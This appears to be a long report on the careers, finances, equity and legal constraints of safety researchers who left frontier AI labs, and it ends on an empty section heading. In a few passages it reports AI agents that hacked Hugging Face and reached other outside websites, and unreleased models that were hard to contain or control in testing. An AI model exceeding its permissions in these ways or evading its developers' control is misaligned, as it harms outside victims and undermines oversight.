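Hitzig, an economist, spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She left because OpenAI introduced advertising in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Edwards reports in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (2026) that Hitzig holds a junior fellowship at the Harvard Society of Fellows, which supports young scholars while they pursue their own work. Of the seven recent leavers, she had the most conventional academic base when she resigned.

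The later exits are too recent to say much about. David Robinson, who argued in his essay that AI labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*), had been out for about two months by early December. Chloé Bakalar was Meta's chief ethicist before she joined OpenAI, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*, so another corporate job would be an ordinary next step for her. It will take until at least the middle of 2027 to know whether the 2026 group produces more solo researchers than the 2024 group.

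### Google DeepMind, and an earlier case at Google

Ngo also had the only period of independent work after Google DeepMind in these nine careers. He was a research engineer there until about 2020 and worked with Leike on early methods for training AI from human feedback. He decided to leave before he had another offer, then spent a year at Cambridge on a PhD in the philosophy of machine learning. He told Hsu that it was barely a field, so he mostly explored whatever interested him. Then Altman contacted him on Facebook, and he joined OpenAI in 2021.

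Ngo has gone independent twice. The first time, he returned to a frontier lab after about a year, for a job with much more freedom than his old one. He thought such a role would have been hard to create at DeepMind, because the company cared more about academic credentials and wanted people with PhDs.

Ngo's description of the two companies may help explain the shortage of DeepMind cases. He said many of his DeepMind colleagues would otherwise have been professors, while people at OpenAI were "weirder" and generally took AGI more seriously. A scientist who leaves DeepMind for a university chair is making an ordinary career move and has no reason to publish a farewell essay about it. This explanation is tentative because Ngo was describing one office around 2020, before DeepMind merged with Google's other main AI group.

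Gebru worked elsewhere in Google, where she co-led an AI ethics team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says that Google fired her; the company said it had accepted her resignation. A year later she launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

Gebru's field, AI ethics, is mostly concerned with existing harms, such as discrimination by automated systems and the treatment of the workers who label data. She has sharply criticized the preoccupation with AGI that brought many of the other eight people into the subject. But her path resembles theirs in that a company's control over publication helped cause her break with it, and she responded by founding her own institution. Leaving a lab to found an institution therefore predates the OpenAI departures of 2024 and does not depend on any particular view of AGI.

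The timing is similar too. DAIR opened twelve months after Gebru left Google, AVERI just under fifteen months after Brundage left OpenAI, and Guidelight about eighteen months after Adler did. Three cases can't establish a normal interval, and any attempts that failed before launch would be missing from this comparison. But they suggest a founder should expect to spend a year or more without an established organization.

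### After 12 and 24 months

Five of the seven recent leavers had been gone for two years by early December 2026, give or take a few weeks in Campbell's case. Their situations at each anniversary were roughly these:

| Situation | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, with or without an affiliation | Adler, Ngo, probably Krueger | Krueger, probably Ngo |
| Starting or running an organization | Brundage | Brundage, Adler |
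| Working for an existing nonprofit | Nobody confirmed | Campbell |
| Back at a frontier lab | Nobody known | Nobody known |
| Unclear | Campbell | Nobody |

Three of the five were probably still working on their own after one year, and two after two years. Two founded organizations, one joined a nonprofit, and none is known to have returned to a lab. The entries marked "probably" are based on undated biographies and the absence of any report that the person had taken a job.

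Brundage's solo period lasted less than nine months and Adler's about eighteen. Ngo's and Krueger's appear to be ongoing, and both have probably passed two years. Statisticians call such ongoing cases censored, meaning that only a minimum length is known. The two finished periods average a little over a year, but that figure makes solo work look shorter than it is because it leaves out the ongoing ones. With all four included, the most anyone can say is that about half of these people had stopped working alone within eighteen months.

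The absence of returns among these five people is weak evidence that returns are rare. If 45% of all such leavers went back to a lab within two years, a random sample of five would still include no returners about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95% confidence level, the count is therefore compatible with a return rate anywhere from zero to about 45%.

These people are not a random sample, because lists of independent researchers drop those who soon return to a lab and omit those who never left the industry, such as Leike and John Schulman. When Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, he wrote that he wanted to return to "hands-on technical work." By February 2025 he was joining a startup founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, two people told Fortune (2025). Dylan Scandinaro moved from safety research at Anthropic to OpenAI in February 2026 and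 became its head of preparedness, according to VKTR.

Labs sometimes rehire people who have left. Fortune reports that Barret Zoph, a research executive, left OpenAI in late 2024, returned in early 2026 and left again five months later. He wasn't on the safety staff, but his case makes it less likely that a resignation by itself rules out a return.

These moves also suggest a division by type of work. Schulman, Leike and Scandinaro are technical people who wanted to work on models directly. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Krueger all worked on policy or governance at OpenAI, and only Adler had mainly run technical safety tests. This would be expected if losing access to models and hardware hurts experimenters more than policy researchers. It also means the five independent careers are very weak evidence of how an experimenter would manage alone.

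The five are also connected. Ngo reported to Brundage, Campbell worked closely with him, and Krueger was in policy research, which Brundage had run. OpenAI dissolved Brundage's last team in the same season that three of the others left. Four of the five careers may therefore reflect what happened to one part of one company, along with the habits and contacts its members shared. This makes the five much weaker evidence than five people from unrelated teams would be.

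### Why nobody knows the rate

No public survey or workforce dataset appears to track safety and policy staff after they leave a frontier lab. The closest thing to a count is the estimate Daniel Kokotajlo gave Goldman in August 2024 of departures from OpenAI's AGI safety staff, but it does not cover what those people did next.

Lists in the press are no better. When Ngo resigned, Transformer, a specialist newsletter that followed the subject closely, named thirteen safety-minded people who had left OpenAI, including him. Only he and Brundage are among the nine people compared here, though some of the others may well have spent time working alone. The list left out two of the five people whose later careers are now easiest to trace, Krueger and Adler. Krueger had announced her departure six months earlier, but Adler had not yet made his public.

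General retention figures cannot show how often safety staff leave, because safety staff are too few to affect them much. A retention rate is the share of a company's employees on one date who still work there a year or two later. If a company has 2,000 employees, 30 of whom work on AGI safety, and 14 of those 30 resign, the safety group loses nearly half its members. The company's retention rate falls by only 0.7 percentage points, which a change in turnover in another department could hide.

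Transfers can also inflate a retention rate. It would have counted everyone on OpenAI's disbanded mission alignment team as retained, even if none of them still worked on alignment. Dismissals lower the rate, although the employee did not choose to leave.

Even a perfectly accurate retention rate for safety staff alone would measure only departures, not what people did afterward. Professional profiles could show where they went, but "independent" on a profile can mean a funded research program, occasional consulting or a gap between jobs. Someone would have to check each case by hand, and people who never update their profiles would still appear to work at the lab.

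A better method would start with a list of names fixed before anyone left. The author lists of safety papers and system cards would work, because they include people who later left quietly as well as those who announced it. Obsolete did the first half of this with OpenAI staff listed as authors on four of Brundage's papers. The second half would be to find out where those who had left were after one year and after two. Author lists omit staff who don't publish, and some people would be impossible to trace, but the result would be a rate with a known denominator, which none of the existing counts can provide.

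## How the work was paid for

How long people worked alone may have depended as much on money as on subject matter. Someone who has sold $2 million of shares can study almost anything for a decade, while someone with six months of savings soon needs a grant or a job, whatever the topic. Journalists have reported the terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic let staff sell shares, and AVERI has named its donors and its fundraising goal, but little is known about what Steven Adler, Richard Ngo or Gretchen Krueger lived on after leaving OpenAI.

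### How equity vests

Researchers who live on savings have the most freedom, since nobody else has to approve their work. For lab staff, the amount saved depends heavily on how much equity had vested when they left. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes the usual startup arrangement, in which the first 25% of a grant vests after a one-year waiting period called the "cliff." The rest typically vests in small steps over the next three years.

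Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab grants a new researcher $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. That comes to about $83,000 a month, but the researcher owns nothing until the cliff has passed. If the share price stays flat, someone who resigns keeps the following:

| Resigns after | 12-month cliff | 6-month cliff | No cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $0 | $333,000 |
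| 6 months | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 12 months | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 30 months | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

The cliff matters only in the first year. A researcher who resigns after 30 months keeps $2.5 million and forfeits the other $1.5 million under any of these schedules. If the share price has tripled by then, they keep $7.5 million and forfeit $4.5 million, so resigning is easier to afford but means giving up more money.

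Labs have shortened the vesting cliff to compete for staff. OpenAI cut it from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told employees that December that it was ending it altogether (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says*, 2025). The stated aim was to let new hires take risks without fearing dismissal before they received any shares (Nusca, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, 2025). As a side effect, a new hire who dislikes what they find can leave within months and still keep some equity.

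Jacob Coxon, the pretraining researcher, is the clearest public example of someone who gave up equity to leave. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, and said the company still had a six-month cliff in September 2026. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him as saying, "I left before any of my equity vested." On the invented schedule above, two more months would have brought him $500,000, but Mills does not report the size of his real grant.

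Coxon offered this as a reason to believe him, since he no longer gained from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He told Mills, however, that he still held equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before. It seems unlikely that he was trying to benefit OpenAI's shareholders by damaging Anthropic, because he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and a slowdown across the industry would presumably hurt OpenAI's shares too. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it has no bearing on whether he was right. His OpenAI shares may be worth a great deal, so he did not necessarily leave without money.

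Mills contrasts him with researchers who resigned over safety after years at a lab, "presumably after their stock vested." That is a reasonable assumption about most of the people who left OpenAI in 2024, who had been there for three years or more, but it doesn't establish how much stock they held or whether they could sell it.

### Selling shares in a private company

Until a company lists its shares, former staff who want to sell theirs mostly depend on it to arrange a tender offer and let them take part. OpenAI revised its rules for these sales in mid-2024, when employees feared losing equity they had already earned, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reposted.

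In the next large sale, in late 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy OpenAI shares, and each eligible person could sell up to $10 million of vested stock. An unnamed source told Fortune (2024) that current employees would get priority if people offered more shares than SoftBank would buy. Former employees might not be able to sell the full $10 million, but OpenAI assured them that they could sell at least $2 million if they held that much.

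Even the lower figure, $2 million, would pay for a long period of independent work. If a third went to tax, the seller would keep about $1.3 million, which would last thirteen years at $100,000 a year, not counting investment returns. Both the tax rate and the spending are guesses, and a family in San Francisco could easily spend twice as much, but the money would still outlast every solo period described so far.

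OpenAI's 2025 share sale was open to current and former employees who had spent at least two years there, Fortune (2025) reports. Miles Brundage, Adler, Ngo and Rosie Campbell had all stayed longer than that, so they were eligible if they still owned vested shares. It is unclear whether any of them sold. The sale closed that October at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI had authorized sales of up to $10.3 billion, but holders sold only $6.6 billion, according to Sharecast News (2025). This suggests that some eligible holders preferred to wait.

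Anthropic arranged a similar sale in February 2026 for current and former employees with at least one year at the company. Outside investors would buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*. Ben's Bites' *Sources*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the total fell short of the $6 billion investors wanted because employees were keeping their shares until the company went public.

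Waiting to sell shares paid off, because Anthropic listed in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, more than four times the February figure. Each share rose by less than that if the company issued new ones in between. A researcher who sold in February to fund a year or two of independent work gave up most of that gain but had money to spend right away, which those who waited still lacked in December.

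Under these tenure rules, leavers' access to money from their shares depends as much on how long they stayed as on how much they earned. Someone who left Anthropic after eleven months could not have sold shares in the February sale, even if some had vested. The people best able to fund their own work are therefore those who spent years at a lab. They are also more likely to have the reputation and contacts to attract other funding.

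### What Anthropic's listing changed

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and trading began the next day. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $87.64 by the close on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). A hypothetical holding of 20,000 shares would have fallen from $2.2 million to under $1.8 million in those three trading days.

Most holders could not have sold in any case, because a lockup bars them from selling their shares for up to 180 days after the listing. It runs until about May 17, 2027, but could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. Canelakes does not give separate terms for former staff, who are presumably among "most holders." As of early December, the listing had therefore changed their wealth on paper far more than the money they had available to live on.

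The larger change comes when the lockup ends. Former employees will then be able to sell whenever and as much as they like, without waiting for Anthropic to organize a sale or decide how long someone must have worked there to take part. Researchers who want to criticize the company will no longer depend on it for a chance to sell their shares. OpenAI's former staff cannot sell this freely while its shares remain private.

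Former employees can also donate their shares, which often saves tax compared with selling them and donating the cash. OpenAI's earlier donation rounds were for current employees, and former employees could be excluded, according to Newsio. In November 2025, the company told current and former staff that they could donate eligible equity again, about eighteen months after first promising employees a new round. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI (finally) resumes program allowing staff to donate equity to charity* (2025) notes that some employees received six-figure equity grants in 2019 that could now become millions of dollars for charity.

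Anthropic's program is more generous. The company matches pledged shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer staff. About half of the workforce takes part. Canelakes cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts the workforce at 5,300, so the average pledge would be nearly $9 million per participant. A few early employees with very large holdings probably account for much of the total.

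Little of this money will reach researchers soon. Many employees can neither sell nor donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Much of what they give will first go into donor-advised funds, accounts in which a donor gives up the money at once and recommends grants from it later. US law doesn't require these accounts to pay out a set amount each year. It bars donors from using them for their own living costs, so a former employee could fund a colleague's research this way but not their own.

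### Grants and fellowships

A grant to an individual usually begins with a proposal and a budget. The funder pays for several months or a year of work and may ask for a report at the end. It rarely asks to approve drafts, but most recipients will need to apply again and may therefore avoid conclusions the funder would dislike.

Four of the field's main funders publish their grants. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mostly supports organizations, as does the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund makes many small grants to individuals. On the website Manifund, people post proposals for donors to fund. A personal grant to Ngo, Krueger or Adler from one of these sources would probably appear in its records. Unless their names appear there, it is only a guess that any of them lived on a grant. The records would also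 leave out gifts from private individuals, and they might list a host organization instead of the researcher.

The Alignment Project, an international fund for independent alignment research, gives an idea of the sums available. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created it with money from governments, philanthropists and companies. The fund typically pays £50,000 to £1 million per project, sometimes with computing resources and expert advice. At the exchange rate in OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, £50,000 is about $67,000, or eight months' funding for someone who needs $100,000 a year.

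OpenAI gave the project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of a total that exceeds £27 million. The company wrote that its grant would not influence how the fund chooses projects and would only pay for more of the proposals experts had already vetted. This is a strong safeguard for applicants because OpenAI can't reward a friendly one or turn down a critic, though it can still decline to contribute to the next round. A cynic might add that the fund's topics, such as complexity theory, game theory and cryptography, rarely produce papers that embarrass a particular company. OpenAI reasoned that labs have the advantage in work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can add more through theory and exploratory work. Such funding would suit someone like Ngo much better than someone who wants to test unreleased models.

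Fellowships fund a person more than a project, which generally gives the funder less influence over any one paper. Zoë Hitzig's junior fellowship at Harvard is the clearest example among recent departures. Such fellowships normally last three years, long enough to start work that might fail. Krueger's affiliation with the Berkman Klein Center and Brundage's non-resident post at the Institute for Progress are harder to classify, since such titles can come with a stipend, a fee for each report or nothing at all. They may help a researcher win a grant even if they don't provide enough to live on.

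### Readers and clients

Brundage and Adler both write newsletters. A newsletter can support its author if enough readers pay, and no single reader has much power over what it contains. But most newsletters have few paying readers. As a hypothetical example, if a subscription costs $80 a year and the platform keeps a tenth, an author needs about 1,400 paying readers to earn $100,000. If 3% of all subscribers pay, that requires a mailing list of more than 46,000 people. Any estimate of what either man earns from readers, if anything, would be a guess.

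An author who depends on subscriptions has a reason to publish often and to sound certain. Readers are more likely to pay for quick commentary on the week's news than for a technical appendix, and alarming posts tend to spread further than careful ones. It would be hard to do much original research while publishing as often as Adler did in mid-2025.

Consulting pays better per hour. A company, investor or government agency buys advice, and the researcher uses the income to support unpaid work. But clients often want confidentiality, so consulting can bring back the publication limits that the researcher left a lab to escape. None of the public biographies shows how much a former staff member earned from consulting.

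### From OpenAI's offer to AVERI's budget

Brundage's funding is the easiest to follow, though it has a gap in the middle. OpenAI offered him money, API credits and early model access, and he put off answering until he had colleagues to decide with. He wrote that they would weigh any loss of independence, real or perceived, against the work the support would make possible, so he did not reject company support on principle.

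It is less clear how he paid his bills over the following months. Halcyon Futures, a nonprofit that backs people who start new AI safety projects, may have given him a grant while he was looking for a project. His launch post for AVERI lists Halcyon only as a donor to the institute, with no date or amount, so an earlier grant to him personally is unconfirmed. He may also have had ample savings, since he had spent more than six years at OpenAI and the company held two large share sales within a year of his departure.

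Much more information is available about AVERI's funding. The $13 million goal that Kahn reported was to cover 14 staff for two years, a planned cost of about $464,000 per person per year.

That figure has to cover salaries and everything else the institute spends, which would normally include benefits, payroll taxes, legal advice, travel, computing and office costs. It is still high for a nonprofit, probably because AVERI needs engineers and lawyers whom the labs would like to hire. Kahn notes that the few people with both the technical and governance knowledge for auditing often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit.

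At the planned rate of spending per person, the $7.5 million AVERI had raised by its launch would pay for about 16 staff-years, enough to fund its original team of seven for a little over two years. This estimate is rough because some costs are the same for seven people as for fourteen. It suggests that the $5.5 million shortfall limited AVERI's growth but did not immediately threaten its survival.

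Brundage's organization, AVERI, planned to spend $6.5 million a year. A newsletter on the hypothetical terms above would need about 90,000 paying readers to bring that in, and the largest typical grant from the Alignment Project would cover about ten weeks. Because Brundage had chosen a subject that required a staff, nearly every funding option open to a person working alone was too small, and he had to raise money from large donors.

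Brundage lists donations from Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company and Sympatico Ventures. Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, gave under their own names. Several current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, also contributed. No donor provides a majority of the money.

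Some of AVERI's money comes from employees of the AI labs it wants outsiders to inspect. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability. Their gifts are modest evidence that some people inside the labs want stronger checks than their companies have accepted. Brundage does not give the donors' names or the amounts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the budget they supply.

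AVERI's rule on company money applies to cash. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab have all offered it API credits, though Brundage does not say in his post whether AVERI has used them. Part of OpenAI's 2024 offer therefore still stands, since its credits remain available even though the company is not on the list of donors.

Cash and credits differ less than the rule implies, because an institute that uses $50,000 of free credits has $50,000 more to spend on something else. Credits are still less useful than cash, and they can't pay a salary, so nobody's job depends on them directly. AVERI also has offers from five companies, so it could lose one and keep working. But if a project concerns a particular company's models, another company's credits can't replace access to them.

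### Conflicts of interest

Someone who leaves a lab to gain independence may still own part of it. A policy researcher who held $2 million of a lab's shares would lose $100,000, about a year's living costs in the earlier example, if a rule lowered the lab's value by 5%. The researcher may well support the rule anyway, but readers have good reason to want to know about the shares.

A shareholder in one lab also has a financial reason to favor rules that cost its rivals more, and someone who has sold all their shares may exaggerate the company's faults to justify having left. Criticism of a company is more persuasive from one of its own shareholders than from a competitor's shareholder, because the company's own shareholder stands to lose money by it.

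Former employees can't always sell their shares to remove a conflict of interest. Those who left OpenAI have to wait for a tender offer that includes them. Those who left Anthropic have to wait for the lockup to end, and many can't give most of their shares away before then either. Until they can sell, they have a financial interest in the company whether they want one or not, and disclosure is the only safeguard left. Brundage cited the industry's financial conflicts of interest as a reason to leave OpenAI. Neither his farewell essay nor the AVERI launch post mentions whether he still holds OpenAI shares, although he may have disclosed this elsewhere.

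Funders face the same problem on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving, one of AVERI's donors, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times, as reported by AsiaOne. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise, so the people who run it have an interest in the company's success.

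After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in two outside organizations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit to which Coefficient had awarded about $36.6 million the previous November. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* argues that such scrutiny will increasingly depend on fortunes made from lab shares. If those shares fell sharply, less money would be available for auditing AI just when, in the article's view, the need for it was growing.

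The argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description. Coefficient's money has so far come overwhelmingly from Facebook wealth, so a fall in AI share prices would not have cut its past grants by much. A crash could also have causes unrelated to safety, such as high interest rates, and might then leave the need for audits unchanged. But the forecast is plausible. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away a tenth each year, that would be $37 billion, many times what any AI safety funder spends now.

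Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, defended philanthropy's role by saying that governments are slow and that "you don't necessarily want [the labs] regulating themselves." He also denied that Coefficient was "the Anthropic Foundation." His argument for philanthropy is a good reason for donors to pay for oversight while governments build their own, but it doesn't settle how an independent researcher should treat money that came from a lab's success.

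AVERI's safeguards only partly protect its funding. It refuses company money, so no lab can threaten to withdraw a grant. It has no majority donor, which reduces the damage if one leaves, though a single donor could still provide 40% of the budget. Neither measure protects it if most of its donors' wealth depends on the same few share prices.

Some of AVERI's donors also have a stake in more auditing. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI and writes standards, and Brundage told Kahn that the company sees audits as a way to check compliance with those standards. The company may benefit if AVERI persuades insurers and governments to require audits. This conflict is milder than if the donor were a lab, because the company wants AVERI to do what it already intended to do. But the conflict could still discourage AVERI from concluding that some audits cost more than they are worth.

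Anthropic's new wealth will make the rule on company money harder to apply. In October 2026 the company announced a Public Benefit Fund, to which it has contributed 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 price. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so a grant from it would be hard to distinguish from Anthropic's own cash. A gift from an employee's donor-advised fund would look like the private donations that AVERI already takes, even if most of the shares in it came from Anthropic's three-for-one match.

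## What former staff may say and what they can still see

Until May 2024, OpenAI employees who resigned risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticize the company. OpenAI has since dropped that condition. Former lab staff normally still owe their old employer confidentiality, though, and the law only sometimes protects them if they break it to report a danger. They also can no longer see unreleased models and internal tests, which a few outside organizations began to see on a larger scale in late 2026.

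### Confidentiality and non-disparagement

A confidentiality duty forbids people from revealing information, whether flattering or damaging, that a company has not made public, such as a model's design or internal test results. Employees usually accept this duty when they join, and it normally still applies after they leave.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, even if the criticism is true and uses only public facts. Companies usually put such clauses in a separation agreement, which departing employees sign in return for money. Employees who never agree to a non-disparagement clause have no such duty after leaving.

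Brundage accused OpenAI of misdescribing its release of GPT-2. The history of that release was already public, so a confidentiality agreement would not have stopped him, but a non-disparagement clause would have. Confidentiality probably restricts safety staff more, because much of what they know comes from tests that the company never published.

### OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024

Obsolete reports that from at least 2019, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime non-disparagement and non-disclosure agreements to keep their vested equity, which was often the vast majority of their pay. Those who refused risked losing pay for work they had already done. The terms also barred people from revealing that the agreement existed, so those who signed could not warn their colleagues.

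Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who quit in April 2024, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He gave details of the terms to Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, whose report appeared the day after Jan Leike left.

OpenAI backed down within a week. Altman wrote on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. The company then released former employees from their non-disparagement obligations, except where these were mutual. If Altman was right, nobody lost shares this way, but a threat can keep people quiet for years even if the company never acts on it. Sayidali and colleagues attribute the reversal to media coverage and note that the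 law had given Kokotajlo little protection.

Former staff still had confidentiality duties. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Kokotajlo and twelve other current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected to these duties in an open letter published that June, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that they were so broad that they kept people from raising concerns.

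Brundage, Steven Adler, Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell all left OpenAI after the retreat, so none of them should have had to choose between keeping their vested shares and being free to criticize the company. Gretchen Krueger announced her departure the same week. People who left earlier, such as Page Hedley, may have needed the company to release them before they could speak freely.

### Exit terms since then

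No exit agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind used in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so the best evidence of what former staff may say is how they have behaved. Jacob Coxon still owned OpenAI shares when he accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The accusation would have been a large risk if his equity had depended on his silence.

Anthropic had also put non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder, acknowledged this in July 2024 and wrote that the company would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Coxon's criticism of Anthropic two years later is consistent with that promise. There is even less evidence about Google DeepMind, because none of the recent public critics left that company.

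Former staff who signed a strict agreement would stay quiet, and if the agreement was itself secret, outsiders would not know it existed. Public criticism from some former staff therefore shows only that the labs do not silence everyone. Nobody outside the companies knows how many took severance pay in return for accepting a clause that restricts what they can say.

The most serious recent dispute was about confidentiality. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around October 1, 2026, and said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, while it examined the Hugging Face hack at OpenAI's request. Korbak, who wrote that talking to METR was his job, claims OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had fired him for how he communicated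 with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR or the hack. On October 8, the three published a four-page letter denying any foul play with METR and denying that they had leaked concerns about the Astra model to the press. Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the evidence is presumably confidential too.

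The letter also described current employees as "afraid to speak." If that is accurate, the dismissals affect former staff too. People who leave a lab can still learn a good deal from friends who work there, but those friends now have more reason to say nothing.

### Whistleblower law after the job ends

Whistleblower laws override some confidentiality duties, but most protect only people who report a violation of the law, and many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers aren't illegal. Some laws, including California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, also protect people who report certain dangers that break no law.

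SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make or enforce a contract that stops a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The text (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.1*) does not list journalists or the public, so if Kokotajlo had gone to Vox after the law took effect, the law would not have protected that disclosure.

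The danger must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the harm must come from a single incident and fit one of a few categories, such as expert help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Employees can report broken laws more freely. For example, any employee can tell the authorities that a large developer has made materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks.

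In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues write that almost no one can prove such a firing was retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

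People who have already left are in a weaker position. The whistleblower section protects employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents, and has no separate provision for former employees. An employee can sue if a lab fires them for a protected report. A person who resigns before reporting might argue that the ban on enforcing gag contracts still covers them, but a court would probably have to decide. Their former employer could still sue them for breach of contract or leave them out of a share sale.

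Former staff who return to the same work as outsiders are no better protected. Amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI adds that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation either. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, though a successful plaintiff can also win damages.

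SB 53 applies only to employment contracts under California law, so it does little for Google DeepMind's staff in London. Britain's Employment Rights Act voids agreements that stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include reporting a danger to health or safety. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2006 that the Act's protection against retaliation continues after the job ends. A former DeepMind researcher in London may therefore be better protected against retaliation than a former OpenAI researcher in San Francisco.

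One US rule clearly covers former staff. The Securities and Exchange Commission bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the commission. The rule became more useful when Anthropic listed its shares, because a misleading statement to investors about safety could be such a violation. It does not help someone worried about a dangerous model that the company has described accurately.

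Congress has considered broader protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one had broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. A draft called the Great American AI Act also has a whistleblower section. Whether any of these would protect someone who had already left depends on whom the final text covers.

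All three were still proposals on August 20, 2026. The House had made little progress on AI bills by then, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the floor. The Senate proposal's best chance was the defense bill, which Congress passes every year, usually in December, but negotiators drop many amendments before the final vote.

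### What leavers can no longer see

Former employees' inside knowledge goes out of date, even if they are free to share all of it. Adler and Ngo left OpenAI in November 2024, so by late 2026 their firsthand knowledge of its models was two years old.

Former staff also lost access to evidence that the companies rarely publish. Lab staff can study a model's raw chain of thought, while the public often gets a summary or nothing. They can compare checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training, to see when an unwanted behavior first appeared. They can read test results that are left out of system cards and ask the colleague who ran the tests what went wrong. They also have enough computing power to repeat a training run with one thing changed, which no grant to an individual is likely to cover.

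In October 2024, Brundage accepted that he would lose some of this. He thought there was "plenty of information in the public domain to justify a sense of urgency," and that he needed to pull it together more persuasively. That argument has held up well. By late 2026 the Hugging Face hack was public knowledge. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), lists further incidents in which OpenAI's agents reached a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites.

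By Koch's account, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach only after Hugging Face announced it, and kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Koch and his coauthors help whistleblowers and were arguing against self-policing, so they had a reason to stress the delays. But each of these incidents had an outside victim who could notice it. If a model misbehaved only within its developer's own systems, there would probably be no public record of it.

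Brundage's belief that the labs had no large lead over public models no longer holds. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests.

The gap matters more for some questions than for others. An advocate who wants Congress to act can still make the case from public evidence. A forecaster who extrapolates from public models will be behind by as much as the internal models are ahead. An outside researcher can't test whether a particular unreleased model deceives its developer. Brundage's later career reflects this, since the audits that AVERI promotes depend on access to what developers keep private.

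### The access agreements of late 2026

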